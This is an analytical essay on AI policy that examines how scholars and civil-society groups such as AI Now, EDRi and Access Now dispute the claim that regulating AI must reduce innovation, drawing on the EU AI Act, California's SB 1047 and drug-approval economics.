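# How AI ethics scholars and civil society reject the innovation-versus-regulation framing

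## What the framing claims, and four ways to reject it

The innovation-versus-regulation framing is the view that more regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means less innovation, so policymakers must choose a point between the two. Ministers, legislators, investors and company executives have relied on it in disputes over AI law in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento since at least 2020.

A loose group of scholars and advocates rejects the framing. It includes the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and is president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. It also includes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does AI research outside the large companies. Two digital rights groups also reject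 the framing: European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations across Europe, and Access Now, which works internationally. These critics make different arguments, and economic evidence is far more relevant to some than to others.

### The case for a trade-off

Complying with a rule takes money and time, because a company has to test its system, write documentation, take legal advice and sometimes wait for an official to approve the result. Large companies can absorb this more easily than start-ups. So some products never get built, and nobody can identify them afterwards. Meanwhile, competitors in countries with lighter rules keep building. If they pull ahead, the stricter country loses an industry and much of its influence over how the technology develops.

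Versions of this argument circulated widely in September 2023, after US senators met privately with technology executives to discuss AI law. Lazzaro (2023) collected several in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*. The investor Elad Gil, who thinks AI is an existential risk over decades, wrote that regulating it now "will only send it overseas". Senator Ted Cruz warned that stifling innovation could help China get ahead. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, quoted by the US broadcaster VOA, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

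Accepting the framing doesn't commit anyone to opposing all rules. Gil worried about the timing of regulation, and Vance worried about excessive regulation. Defenders of the framing do have to claim that rules reduce innovation and that a government should consider this loss before it legislates.

### Three uses of the framing

In 2020, while the European Commission was preparing the EU's first general law on AI, Denmark and 13 other member states, including France, Spain and Poland, set out their position in *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. They called on the EU to avoid "burdensome barriers and requirements which can be a hindrance for innovation" and wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". To supplement existing law, they preferred voluntary labels and self-regulation, in which companies set and check their own standards.

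The same ministers also argued that innovation and trustworthiness go together. People will not take up a technology they distrust, they said, so European companies could gain an advantage by being the trustworthy choice. They thought binding requirements conflicted with innovation but protecting people did not, and they expected companies to earn trust without many such requirements.

They got a binding law anyway, the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU published in its final form in July 2024. The Act scales duties to the risk of each use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. These prohibitions are bright-line rules, meaning that they forbid a named practice outright, though many have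 exceptions. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider has to meet a set of requirements before putting one on the market, such as running a risk-management system and controlling the quality of the data, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product already covered by safety law, such as a car or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose the Act lists separately, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Some providers of other systems must meet transparency requirements, for instance when their systems generate synthetic images or text, but the Act leaves most systems essentially unregulated. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have their own chapter. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliamentary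 Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), they will start in December 2027 and August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, pushed the dates back.

The American examples are blunter. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered the largest AI models, those that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to publish how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and it would have made them liable for catastrophes. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. As quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". They thought that methods for measuring AI risks were still too immature to write into law, and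 that the bill's sponsor had focused on hypothetical disasters while largely ignoring deepfakes and disinformation.

Four days later, two of the eight set out the economic objections more fully in a letter to the Speaker of the State Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) predicted that developers would stop releasing their models openly, for others to download and modify, and that much of the open-source work would move to another jurisdiction. Small companies, they argued, would then find it harder to compete. They added that the American lead over China was not guaranteed. In their view, the bill would do too much economic harm for the little safety it added. But they supported some parts of it, including its protection for whistleblowers, and said they would back a narrower law against harms already under way. Industry groups objected more broadly. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024),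 a joint letter from technology trade associations, warned that the requirements would "fundamentally undermine innovation". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September but gave a different reason. He said it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting.

In his executive order of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump hardly weighs innovation against public protection. He revoked policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and set the aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that aim. The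 order contains no example of a product that the earlier policies had held back, and no estimate of what the public might lose without them. The 14 European governments had at least asked for a balance, whereas Trump's order starts from the assumption that existing rules hold back innovation and leaves officials only to identify which ones.

### Four replies

The argument has parts that can fail separately. One is a factual claim, that rules reduce innovation. Another is a judgement of value, that the public is worse off for the loss. Defenders also assume that officials may weigh the loss against the protection a rule gives. Critics have attacked all of these, and they have attacked the people who make the argument as well. Their replies come down to four:

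- Innovation is not good in itself.
- The appeal to innovation serves the companies that make it.
- Basic rights may not be traded for commercial gain.
- Well-made rules do not reduce useful innovation and may increase it.

Only the claim about well-made rules contradicts the idea of a trade-off. A person could believe everything else on the list and still agree that each new law prevents some innovation.

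Chander and Jakubowska argued against the idea that innovation is "an unequivocal good in itself" in *Attention EU regulators*, their 2020 reply to the 14 governments on behalf of EDRi and Access Now. They said that some innovations threaten people's rights while promising large profits, and gave the examples of mass surveillance and predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crimes or offenders. On this view, a law that stops a company from building such a system is meant to reduce innovation. The number of products lost to a law therefore can't show whether the law was a mistake unless we also know which products they were.

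Some innovations are harmful, but few defenders of the framing need to deny that. Lofgren and Eshoo said that SB 1047 would damage open-source development, which they considered useful and also good for safety, but they never said that all innovation is good. To answer them, a critic has to go beyond the general point that some innovations are harmful and argue either that open-source development is less valuable than they think or that the bill would not have damaged it.

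The charge of self-interest is aimed at the people who use the framing. Lazzaro reminded readers that venture capitalists "have a vested interest in letting AI run wild". The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) extends the charge to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to work across most domains. It argues that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing to a few large companies and gives governments an excuse not to act on the systems already in use. Testing that account of who gains requires evidence about lobbying and markets. Even if the account is correct, the trade-off could still be real, because people often profit from saying things that are true. A drug company has a motive to say that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work, but the motive justifies asking for evidence from someone other than the company.

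Some of that evidence, or at least some of the opinion, does come from elsewhere. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The interests are not all on one side either. When the Senate's majority leader asked the executives at the 2023 meeting whether government needed to regulate AI, all of them raised their hands. Gil argued that regulation would favour the biggest companies, and Lofgren and Eshoo feared the same from SB 1047. They cited testimony by Emily Bender, one of the scholars the AI Now Institute relies on to dispute the companies' claims about AGI. So distrust of large AI companies can lead people to oppose an AI law as well as support one.

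An argument from rights changes what officials may weigh. Chander and Jakubowska asked for a law that puts the protection of rights ahead of other considerations, and repeated a line from EDRi's members that "nobody's rights should be sacrificed at the altar of innovation". They gave the case of a person who stays away from a protest because the city is using live facial recognition. If that person's loss of freedom can't sensibly be quantified, it can't be subtracted from the economic benefit, and a calculation that goes ahead anyway will tend to leave it out. Someone who reasons this way can grant that a ban on live facial recognition would deprive European companies of a market, but would say that the companies were never entitled to it.

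European law does weigh rights, though, including against one another, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the freedom to conduct a business. In 2026, legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) calls the ban a justified interference with free expression and the freedom to do business, and points out how closely it was tailored. A company's interests therefore count even in an argument about rights. But the legislators considered whether the limit on business was proportionate to the protection of other people, whereas the framing would have them weigh the images' value to the economy against the harm they cause.

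The remaining claim is that good rules do not prevent useful innovation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, made a mild version of it when he said that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive", as Government Technology reported in *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) go further in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* and call the opposition a false dichotomy. They expect regulation to give companies legal certainty and win customers' trust. One of their mechanisms is the EU AI Act's regulatory sandbox, in which a developer tests a system under a public authority's supervision before selling it. Officials help the developer find risks and understand the legal requirements. The resulting documents speed up the formal assessment, so early compliance work could save the company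 time later.

Their historical evidence is weaker than the mechanism. In 1959, they report, about one departure in 25,000 in the United States and Canada put a passenger in a fatal crash. After decades of tightening regulation, the odds in the United States and the EU are about 1 in 29 million. These figures show an enormous gain in safety, but by themselves they don't show whether aircraft makers would have brought out more or fewer new designs under looser rules. Eguiluz and colleagues also treat innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". Under that definition, a profitable but harmful product that the law keeps off the market doesn't count as a lost innovation, so the trade-off shrinks partly because of how they define the word. Their view about which innovations matter is defensible, but it repeats the claim that innovation is not good in itself and doesn't support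 the factual claim about how rules affect the rest.

Taken literally, the framing's factual claim is that useful innovation falls whenever rules get stricter. Critics can refute this in general by finding one range of strictness where stricter rules don't reduce it. That shouldn't be hard, because the 14 governments themselves believed that people avoid technology they don't trust. To win a dispute over an actual law, critics also have to show that the law, with its particular deadlines and paperwork, falls within such a range. Chander and Jakubowska came close to this question when they doubted that companies would become trustworthy without any "barriers and requirements", but neither they nor the ministers offered any measurement.

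A defence of regulation that rests on its economic benefits accepts innovation as the test, so it is weakened if the rule turns out to hold useful products back. A reliable estimate of how many such products the EU AI Act had prevented would be a serious problem for Eguiluz and colleagues. Chander and Jakubowska could accept the same estimate and still call for the ban on facial recognition.

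## Who gains from appeals to innovation: Whittaker, Gebru and AI Now's landscape reports

Critics who accuse AI companies of self-interest have to show more than who benefits. AI Now tried to do this in two long surveys of the industry, *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) and *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). *Artificial Power* updates the account, with contributions and feedback from Whittaker and Gebru, among many others.

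### What AI companies need, and who has it

"There is no AI without Big Tech," the AI Now Institute wrote in 2023. It used "Big Tech" to mean the few large technology companies, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, that control much of the data and computing AI needs. These companies hold enormous records of people's behaviour, which help them build consumer products. They also own the data centres that most AI start-ups have to rent, and AI Now compared the start-ups to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Microsoft had recently threatened to restrict access to its search data for customers who were building rivals to GPT-4, which Microsoft used through its partnership with OpenAI. Governments also increasingly treat the large companies as strategic assets that policy should help and never restrain.

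If a few companies control all this, they will collect much of the gain from faster AI development. They also benefit when people equate AI with progress, because anyone who wants to restrict a product then seems to oppose progress. AI Now rejects that equation because it found systems in areas such as hiring, healthcare and education that did not work as advertised, made frequent errors or discriminated. It also argues that no use of AI is bound to spread. In 2018 facial recognition seemed set to become widespread, but local campaigns then persuaded cities in the United States and elsewhere to ban it.

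A reader can accept either the point about progress or the point about power without accepting the other. AI could benefit nearly everyone and still make a few companies too powerful, and it could do harm even if many small companies controlled it. The facial recognition bans are evidence that the public can refuse a technology, but we can't tell from them whether the cities lost anything useful.

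Independent research normally helps test self-interested claims, but Whittaker (2021) argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that such research is in danger. She attributed the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to concentrated data and computing power, not scientific breakthroughs. Universities that want to study modern AI therefore depend on the companies that hold these resources, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about them. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

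Whittaker spent 13 years at Google and helped lead protests there over alleged sexual harassment and military AI work, according to Time's *Meredith Whittaker*. She left in 2019, saying the company had retaliated against her, which Google denied. If she is right about research, a shortage of independent studies showing harm shouldn't reassure anyone, though it doesn't prove harm either. Her argument gives governments a reason to fund research that the companies don't control, but the results would take time.

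Gebru has argued that for-profit companies will not regulate themselves without outside pressure. She also objects that a few wealthy people present their own picture of the future as inevitable. In a 2024 New York Times essay, she asked who technology is really for, as Navaroli (2025) recalled in *Through to Thriving* when introducing an interview with her.

The objection to inevitability matters because the innovation-versus-regulation framing treats innovation as an amount. If AI can develop in only one direction, a regulator can only decide how fast it goes, and every rule slows it down. Gebru and AI Now think it could develop in several directions, so a rule that closes one off might send money and talent into another. AI Now argues that making models ever larger was a choice, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched leading American models in early 2025 at a far smaller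 scale. In February 2026 AI Now and two partner organisations published AI Now's interview with Gebru on frugal AI.

Showing that another direction exists is easier than getting anyone to take it. AI Now reports that OpenAI announced a $100 billion investment in data centres within weeks of DeepSeek's release. The large companies now sell small models too, but they keep building bigger ones.

### The race with China

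In 2019 Whittaker called the idea of a technology race with China "a really convenient narrative". In remarks that appear in AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*, she said it implied that regulation, accountability and pausing to think about ethics would all get in the way of "winning".

Four years later the AI Now Institute collected examples of arguments against regulation that cited competition with China. In 2018 a press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, published a paper presenting a set of competition bills as threats to national security. Twelve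 former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to Big Tech. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill.

These examples are good evidence of motive, because the companies and their allies gave the same answer to competition law, privacy law and consent rules, which suggests that they did not consider any of them carefully. AI Now also disputes the premise that Chinese companies operate without rules. By 2023 China had passed data protection laws and taken action under competition law against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. That is a fair reply to Zuckerberg but a weaker one to Lofgren and Eshoo, who worried that one American bill would cost the United States part of its lead, whatever rules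 China has.

By 2025 the AI race had become a reason to subsidise AI companies as well as to leave them alone, but not all of them gained. Limits on chip exports to China and other countries closed off a large market for Nvidia and Oracle, and both companies objected. Security worries can also lead to oversight, so the race argument doesn't always protect the companies, even when the politician using it is friendly to them. Huamani reported in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release.

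### After SB 1047

In one chapter of its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute describes how regulation came to be seen as an obstacle to innovation, and treats SB 1047 as the turning point. In 2023, AI companies had said they supported regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that it was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain of this.

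After Newsom's veto, Republicans targeted groups that promoted similar laws. A new California bill, SB 813, gained support. It would let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defense against lawsuits. The EU dropped a planned law on AI liability.

The innovation-versus-regulation framing predates the fight over SB 1047, which AI Now says "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation". The 14 European governments were already worrying about "burdensome barriers" in 2020, and AI Now complained in its own 2023 report of a widespread belief that regulation chills progress. SB 1047 drew more attention to the framing, and prominent Democrats adopted it.

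The chapter is more convincing on how governments offered money, energy and land instead of regulating. Myers West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, gave a Senate committee American examples, including federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. The US government thus intervenes in the AI market on the companies' side, and debates about regulation versus innovation tend to leave that out.

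AI Now also argues that regulation can help innovation, because stable rules and open competition give newcomers an equal chance. Unlike its argument about who gains, this is a prediction about how markets will respond, and it needs economic evidence. The chapter gives no example of a law that had this effect.

AI Now made a related prediction in June 2026, when it joined a coalition against a draft federal law that would override state AI laws. The coalition's letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), praises parts of the draft, including its transparency requirements for the largest developers. In the text published by Check My Ads, the signatories add that protecting people from harm earns "the public trust that lets the technology succeed". The 14 governments had said much the same about trust but drew the opposite conclusion about binding rules.

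Companies that ask for regulation complicate the charge that the industry appeals to innovation out of self-interest. Huamani reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the existing rules for aircraft, cars and drugs as models for AI. The AI Now Institute offered an explanation for such cases in 2023, when it described how companies that faced calls to ban facial recognition switched from resisting regulation to supporting weak versions of it. In Washington state, for example, Microsoft backed a law that required audits, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology altogether.

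The Washington example is a good one. But if a company counts as selfish whether it opposes or supports a law, nothing it does can count against the theory. A fairer test is whether the law would stop the company from doing something profitable. The Washington law does badly on that test. If Amodei wants regulators to approve models before release, as they approve aircraft and drugs, his proposal does much better.

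### Surveillance as a business model

At a technology conference in 2023, Whittaker said that "AI is a surveillance technology" and a way to "entrench and expand the surveillance business model", in which companies make money from personal data. Castro replied in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants policymakers to focus on AI's benefits.

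Castro judges a technology by its primary purpose. A wiretap exists for surveillance, but people also use binoculars to watch sport and wildlife, and he thinks AI is more like binoculars. It can look for tumours in medical images, improve crop yields or write computer code, none of which is meant to monitor anybody.

He is right about the uses, and Whittaker has since given another example. In a February 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute, she explained that Signal runs a small AI model that finds faces in photographs so that users can blur them, and that the photographs never leave the phone.

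Castro's examples don't address Whittaker's point about the business model, though. A company can sell a harmless coding assistant that it funded with advertising based on personal data. Myers West says Big Tech's own revenues paid for most AI infrastructure for years, and Brennan and colleagues note that Meta is investing heavily in AI for advertising. But AI's dependence on these revenues is weakening as the companies borrow. Big Tech issued $121 billion in new debt in 2025, and analysts expected far more in 2026. Whittaker's claim works better as an account of how the industry grew than as a definition of AI.

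Castro adds that privacy activists attack AI because it is the only way they can "stay relevant". He is now accusing the critics of self-interest, but that accusation does not refute the arguments of either side.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers

In 2023 AI Now said that AI start-ups generally compete to be bought by a Big Tech company. Nobody has bought OpenAI or Anthropic, and by late 2026 they were making some of the most capable models in the world, but they still depend on larger companies for computing power and money. Brennan and colleagues name Microsoft as OpenAI's backer, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Myers West told the Senate committee that OpenAI had signed deals worth more than a trillion dollars, including $300 billion with Oracle, $38 billion with Amazon and $250 billion with Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

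The suppliers also depend on OpenAI. Myers West warned that if OpenAI's revenue falls short, it will fail to meet its obligations to companies that have similar arrangements with one another. So "no AI without Big Tech" is still roughly right about infrastructure but less accurate about who designs the leading models, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the companies that AI Now listed as Big Tech in 2023.

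Chinese developers are a harder case because several of them publish models that anyone can download and run. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use such models, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in November 2026. A business that runs one on its own machines doesn't need a Big Tech company to supply the model.

Whittaker addressed this objection in her interview for the AI Now Institute. She agreed that open models can be useful, for instance to a firm that must keep its data confidential. But she said they do not undo the concentration of power, because AI still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and the largest companies still control distribution and set the standards. She described two poles of power, one in the United States and one in China.

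On her account, the slogan should be that there is no advanced AI without enormous computing resources, some of them Chinese. This is easier to defend, but it weakens the remedy, because American competition law could break up Google and leave the Chinese companies as they were.

### If the technology works

Brennan and colleagues also treated much of AI's promise as hype. They wrote in June 2025 that no profitable uses existed or were "even on the horizon", and that AI systems often failed at basic tasks in real settings. On AGI, the AI Now Institute drew on scholars who think large models cannot create and can only remix what people have already made. It also dismissed a well-known test of advanced mathematics as measuring a very narrow ability.

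This is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even if Claude remixed existing work, the result was new, and mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than 160 years.

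Myers West told the Senate that AI companies' revenues were growing quickly by June 2026, although the companies were subsidising their prices. She also cited a survey by the consultancy Bain, in which nearly 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected.

AI Now's argument about power still holds, because it never depended on the technology being weak. Brennan and colleagues said their warning held "whether or not the technology even works well". Myers West told the senators that the harms could occur especially "if things go exactly as the industry intends". Control over a system that can prove famous conjectures is surely worth more than control over an unreliable chatbot.

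But AI Now can no longer dismiss the trade-off by arguing that AI is mostly hype and that a strict rule would therefore deprive the public of very little. If the systems can do work of this quality, a rule that delays one of them by a year might also delay a useful discovery. A critic then has to argue that the protection is worth the delay, or that the rule won't cause one. AI Now also needs new support for its scepticism about extreme risks, because it can't rely on the models being weak. In November 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *Featured Work*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was still separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and she may be right.

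Myers West has a newer argument that the AI boom may itself hold back innovation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. She told the senators that this spending pulls capital away from manufacturing and other kinds of research. She also cited an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that a material part of AI's boost to the American economy would come from chipmakers' profits, which do not flow back into the rest of the economy.

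Such crowding out would be a real drawback, and the usual framing ignores it. However, Myers West raised it as a possibility, and whether it is a loss overall depends on what the money buys. At the same hearing, Rinehart's *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026) pointed to a growing number of randomised trials in areas such as customer support, software development and legal analysis. These trials can show what AI adds to particular kinds of work, but not what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

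### Redefining innovation

Some critics prefer to keep the word "innovation" and change what it covers. Eguiluz and colleagues treat innovation as responsible by definition, and Amnesty International came close to this in April 2026, when it linked true innovation to benefit for society.

AI Now has faced a similar choice over "impact", the theme of an international AI summit in India in February 2026. Its *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) recommends that campaigners defend the idea that technology can help people but insist on specific, grounded claims about how, instead of trying to reclaim such terms or rejecting them.

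The redefinition lacks specific claims. Suppose a law requires developers to test and document software before selling it. One developer has a program that ranks job applicants unfairly, and another has a program that finds tumours in scans. Under the new definition, only the tumour program is an innovation, but the law delays both, and nobody can be sure which one qualifies until someone has tested them.

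The definition gives officials a better way to measure a law's effect on innovation. They would count the helpful products the law prevents rather than every start-up that closes. They would still need to find that number and decide who has to prove that a product is helpful.

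## Who must prove that a system is safe or harmful: Zero Trust AI Governance and the European rights argument

Timnit Gebru complained in an Associated Press interview, *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), that whenever technology companies introduce something new, "the onus is on the citizens to prove that something is harmful". She said that talk of regulation comes years later, when the companies have moved on to the next thing. She wanted a law that makes technology companies prove they aren't causing harm, and pointed out that drug companies face punishment if they fail to look for harm.

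The burden of proof is the duty to prove that a system is safe or that it is harmful. The side that bears this burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so a legislature that assigns it decides many disputes in advance.

In August 2023 three American groups built a wider programme on the same idea. Accountable Tech (2023), which campaigns against the power of Big Tech, announced it with AI Now and the privacy organisation EPIC. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) shares its name with a computer security practice in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside it. The framework has three principles: enforce existing laws now, prefer bright-line rules, and make companies prove at each stage of a system's life that it isn't harmful.

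### Existing laws and outright bans

The groups start with existing law because AI is already causing harm. They accuse executives of supporting slow proposals, such as a new federal agency, to delay accountability. Civil rights law prohibits employers from discriminating, whether or not they use software to do it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. The groups also want officials to support people who sue over AI's harms. They argue that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, should not shield companies from liability for what their chatbots write.

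The second principle comes from a distrust of complicated rules. The groups argue that a regime built on audits or voluntary compliance can appear strong while overburdening small businesses and leaving officials unable to enforce it. They would instead ban practices including predictive policing, social scoring, emotion recognition, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring, firing or management of workers. They would also ban surveillance-based advertising and most secondary uses of personal data.

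The groups would also bar the dominant cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from owning or holding a stake in large-scale commercial AI. They cite earlier American rules that kept railways, banks and telephone companies out of businesses that relied on their networks. Today the ban would force Microsoft to sell its share of OpenAI, and Google to give up either its cloud business or its AI models.

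The groups expected this to slow the rush to release unsafe products, but it probably would not. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete after a split, perhaps under more pressure to earn money quickly. The ban makes more sense as a remedy for the concentrated power that AI Now describes in its landscape reports.

### Proof before release

The groups use drug approval to explain their third principle. A pharmaceutical company tests a compound on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, for permission to test it on people. After three phases of clinical trials, the company can apply to sell the drug, and the FDA decides whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved, and monitoring continues after approval.

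They said they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", and that AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a longer study published a year later, has a chapter on the challenges. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should judge safety and effectiveness together, whereas AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether systems work. A useless drug can hurt a patient who takes it instead of a good one, and useless software can do harm in the same way. But the FDA can test a drug for its intended use, while people use general-purpose models for things their developers never thought of.

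### A tool that ranks job applicants

A program that ranks job applicants, one of the groups' examples, suits the comparison better because it has a single purpose. Before selling it, the developer would have to document the foreseeable harms and its plans to limit them, and show that the program works as advertised, for instance that the people it ranks highly do the job well. A regulator could demand more tests or changes before approving it. After approval, a public version of the documents would go into a federal database.

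One of the tests would look for discrimination. Suppose the program shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The gap is three percentage points, but chance could produce a gap of that size. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the true gap could range from about one point in women's favour to about seven in men's. If the applicants bear the burden of proof, they lose, because the test doesn't show that the program discriminates. If the developer bears it and the regulator tolerates a gap of up to five points, the developer loses, because the test doesn't rule out a larger one.

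More testing would help the developer, but it can't prove that the program is harmless. With about 4,000 men and 4,000 women and the same shortlisting rates, the developer could just rule out a gap above five percentage points. It could never rule out every gap, and it would still have to test for age, race and disability. So somebody has to decide how large a gap matters and how certain the developer must be. The groups left this to later standards, which would vary by type of AI. That's reasonable, but it brings back some of the complicated judgement that they wanted bright-line rules to replace.

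Once employers start using the program, the groups would require yearly assessments of its effects on civil rights and privacy, with independent auditors who have full access to the data. This monitoring matters because an employer's applicants may differ from the people in the original test. Applicants would also learn that an AI system is assessing them and would have an easy way to complain.

Some versions of the program would be illegal however well they tested. One that infers enthusiasm from applicants' faces in video interviews breaks the ban on emotion recognition, and an employer that lets the program hire and reject people with no human decision breaks the ban on fully automated hiring. The second ban is less clear than it looks. If a recruiter gets 500 applications and reads only the program's top 20, a person makes the final choice, but the program alone has rejected 480 people.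 The framework has no definition of "fully automated" that would settle this case, so a company could escape the ban by paying someone to approve the program's decisions without reviewing them.

### What drug approval cost

Economists have argued for half a century about whether drug approval does more harm than good. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work, not just that they are safe. In a 1973 study of the effects, the economist Sam Peltzman counted about 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active compound never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argued that the slowdown cost consumers substantially more than the law saved them. By 1976, according to the same article, a new drug cost an estimated 10 to 20 times as much to develop as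 in the early 1960s.

Economists soon disputed the study. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on it in the same journal in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). One difficulty is that other things also changed in the 1960s, and later researchers used the British drug industry as a control to isolate the law's effect. Another is that some of the missing drugs may have been useless, and Congress intended to keep such drugs off the market. Peltzman tried to estimate the value of the lost drugs as well as their number, but the value is much harder to know.

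*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, partly supports his worry about delay. It finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But another of its findings doesn't fit the innovation-versus-regulation framing. After 2017, lower regulatory barriers brought more generic drugs, the cheaper copies of existing medicines, onto the market. The paper finds that easing these barriers discouraged innovation, presumably because copies reduce what an inventor can earn, but that consumers gained more from competition than they lost.

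AI Now should worry more about which companies can afford the proof. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that changes in regulation had been a major factor in raising the costs and risks of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. A company with millions of job applications on file can easily test its program on 8,000 people, but a start-up may not be able to. If the third principle had this effect on AI, it would strengthen Big Tech, which is the groups' own complaint about audits. Bans avoid this problem because not building something costs almost nothing. A public laboratory that ran the tests for everyone would also help small companies.

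Delay may also lead an employer that can't yet buy an approved ranking program to paste applications into a general chatbot, which nobody has tested for hiring.

### Evidence of benefits, and rights instead of risks

European groups had asked for a similar reversal before the American framework existed. In 2020 Chander and Jakubowska complained that a European Parliament report promised large benefits from AI, including lower carbon emissions and less social inequality. They wanted regulators to demand evidence of these benefits "instead of seeking evidence of harm". Anyone developing or deploying an AI system in any field would have to publish an assessment of its effect on human rights, and the people affected could challenge it.

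Benefits are easier to prove than harmlessness. A company that says its program finds better employees can test that claim, and if the claim is false, the public loses little when the program stays off the market. But a rule requiring such proof for every AI system would also cover spam filters and spelling checkers. Officials who had to read assessments of all these systems would have less time for assessments of the ones used in policing.

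Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* makes a more fundamental objection. It appeared a few months before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Risk-based regulation ties a company's duties to the estimated risk, while rights-based regulation gives people rights that hold regardless of the estimate. Access Now wrote that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". It also argued that a company assessing its own product has a reason to play down the risk, and that a dangerous system wrongly classified as low-risk would escape proper oversight. The final AI Act does let some providers decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk.

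Access Now's model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Access Now quoted Europe's data protection authorities, who had said that companies must respect people's rights under EU law regardless of the level of risk. For example, if someone asks a shop for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, the shop can't refuse on the grounds that the data are unlikely to do any harm.

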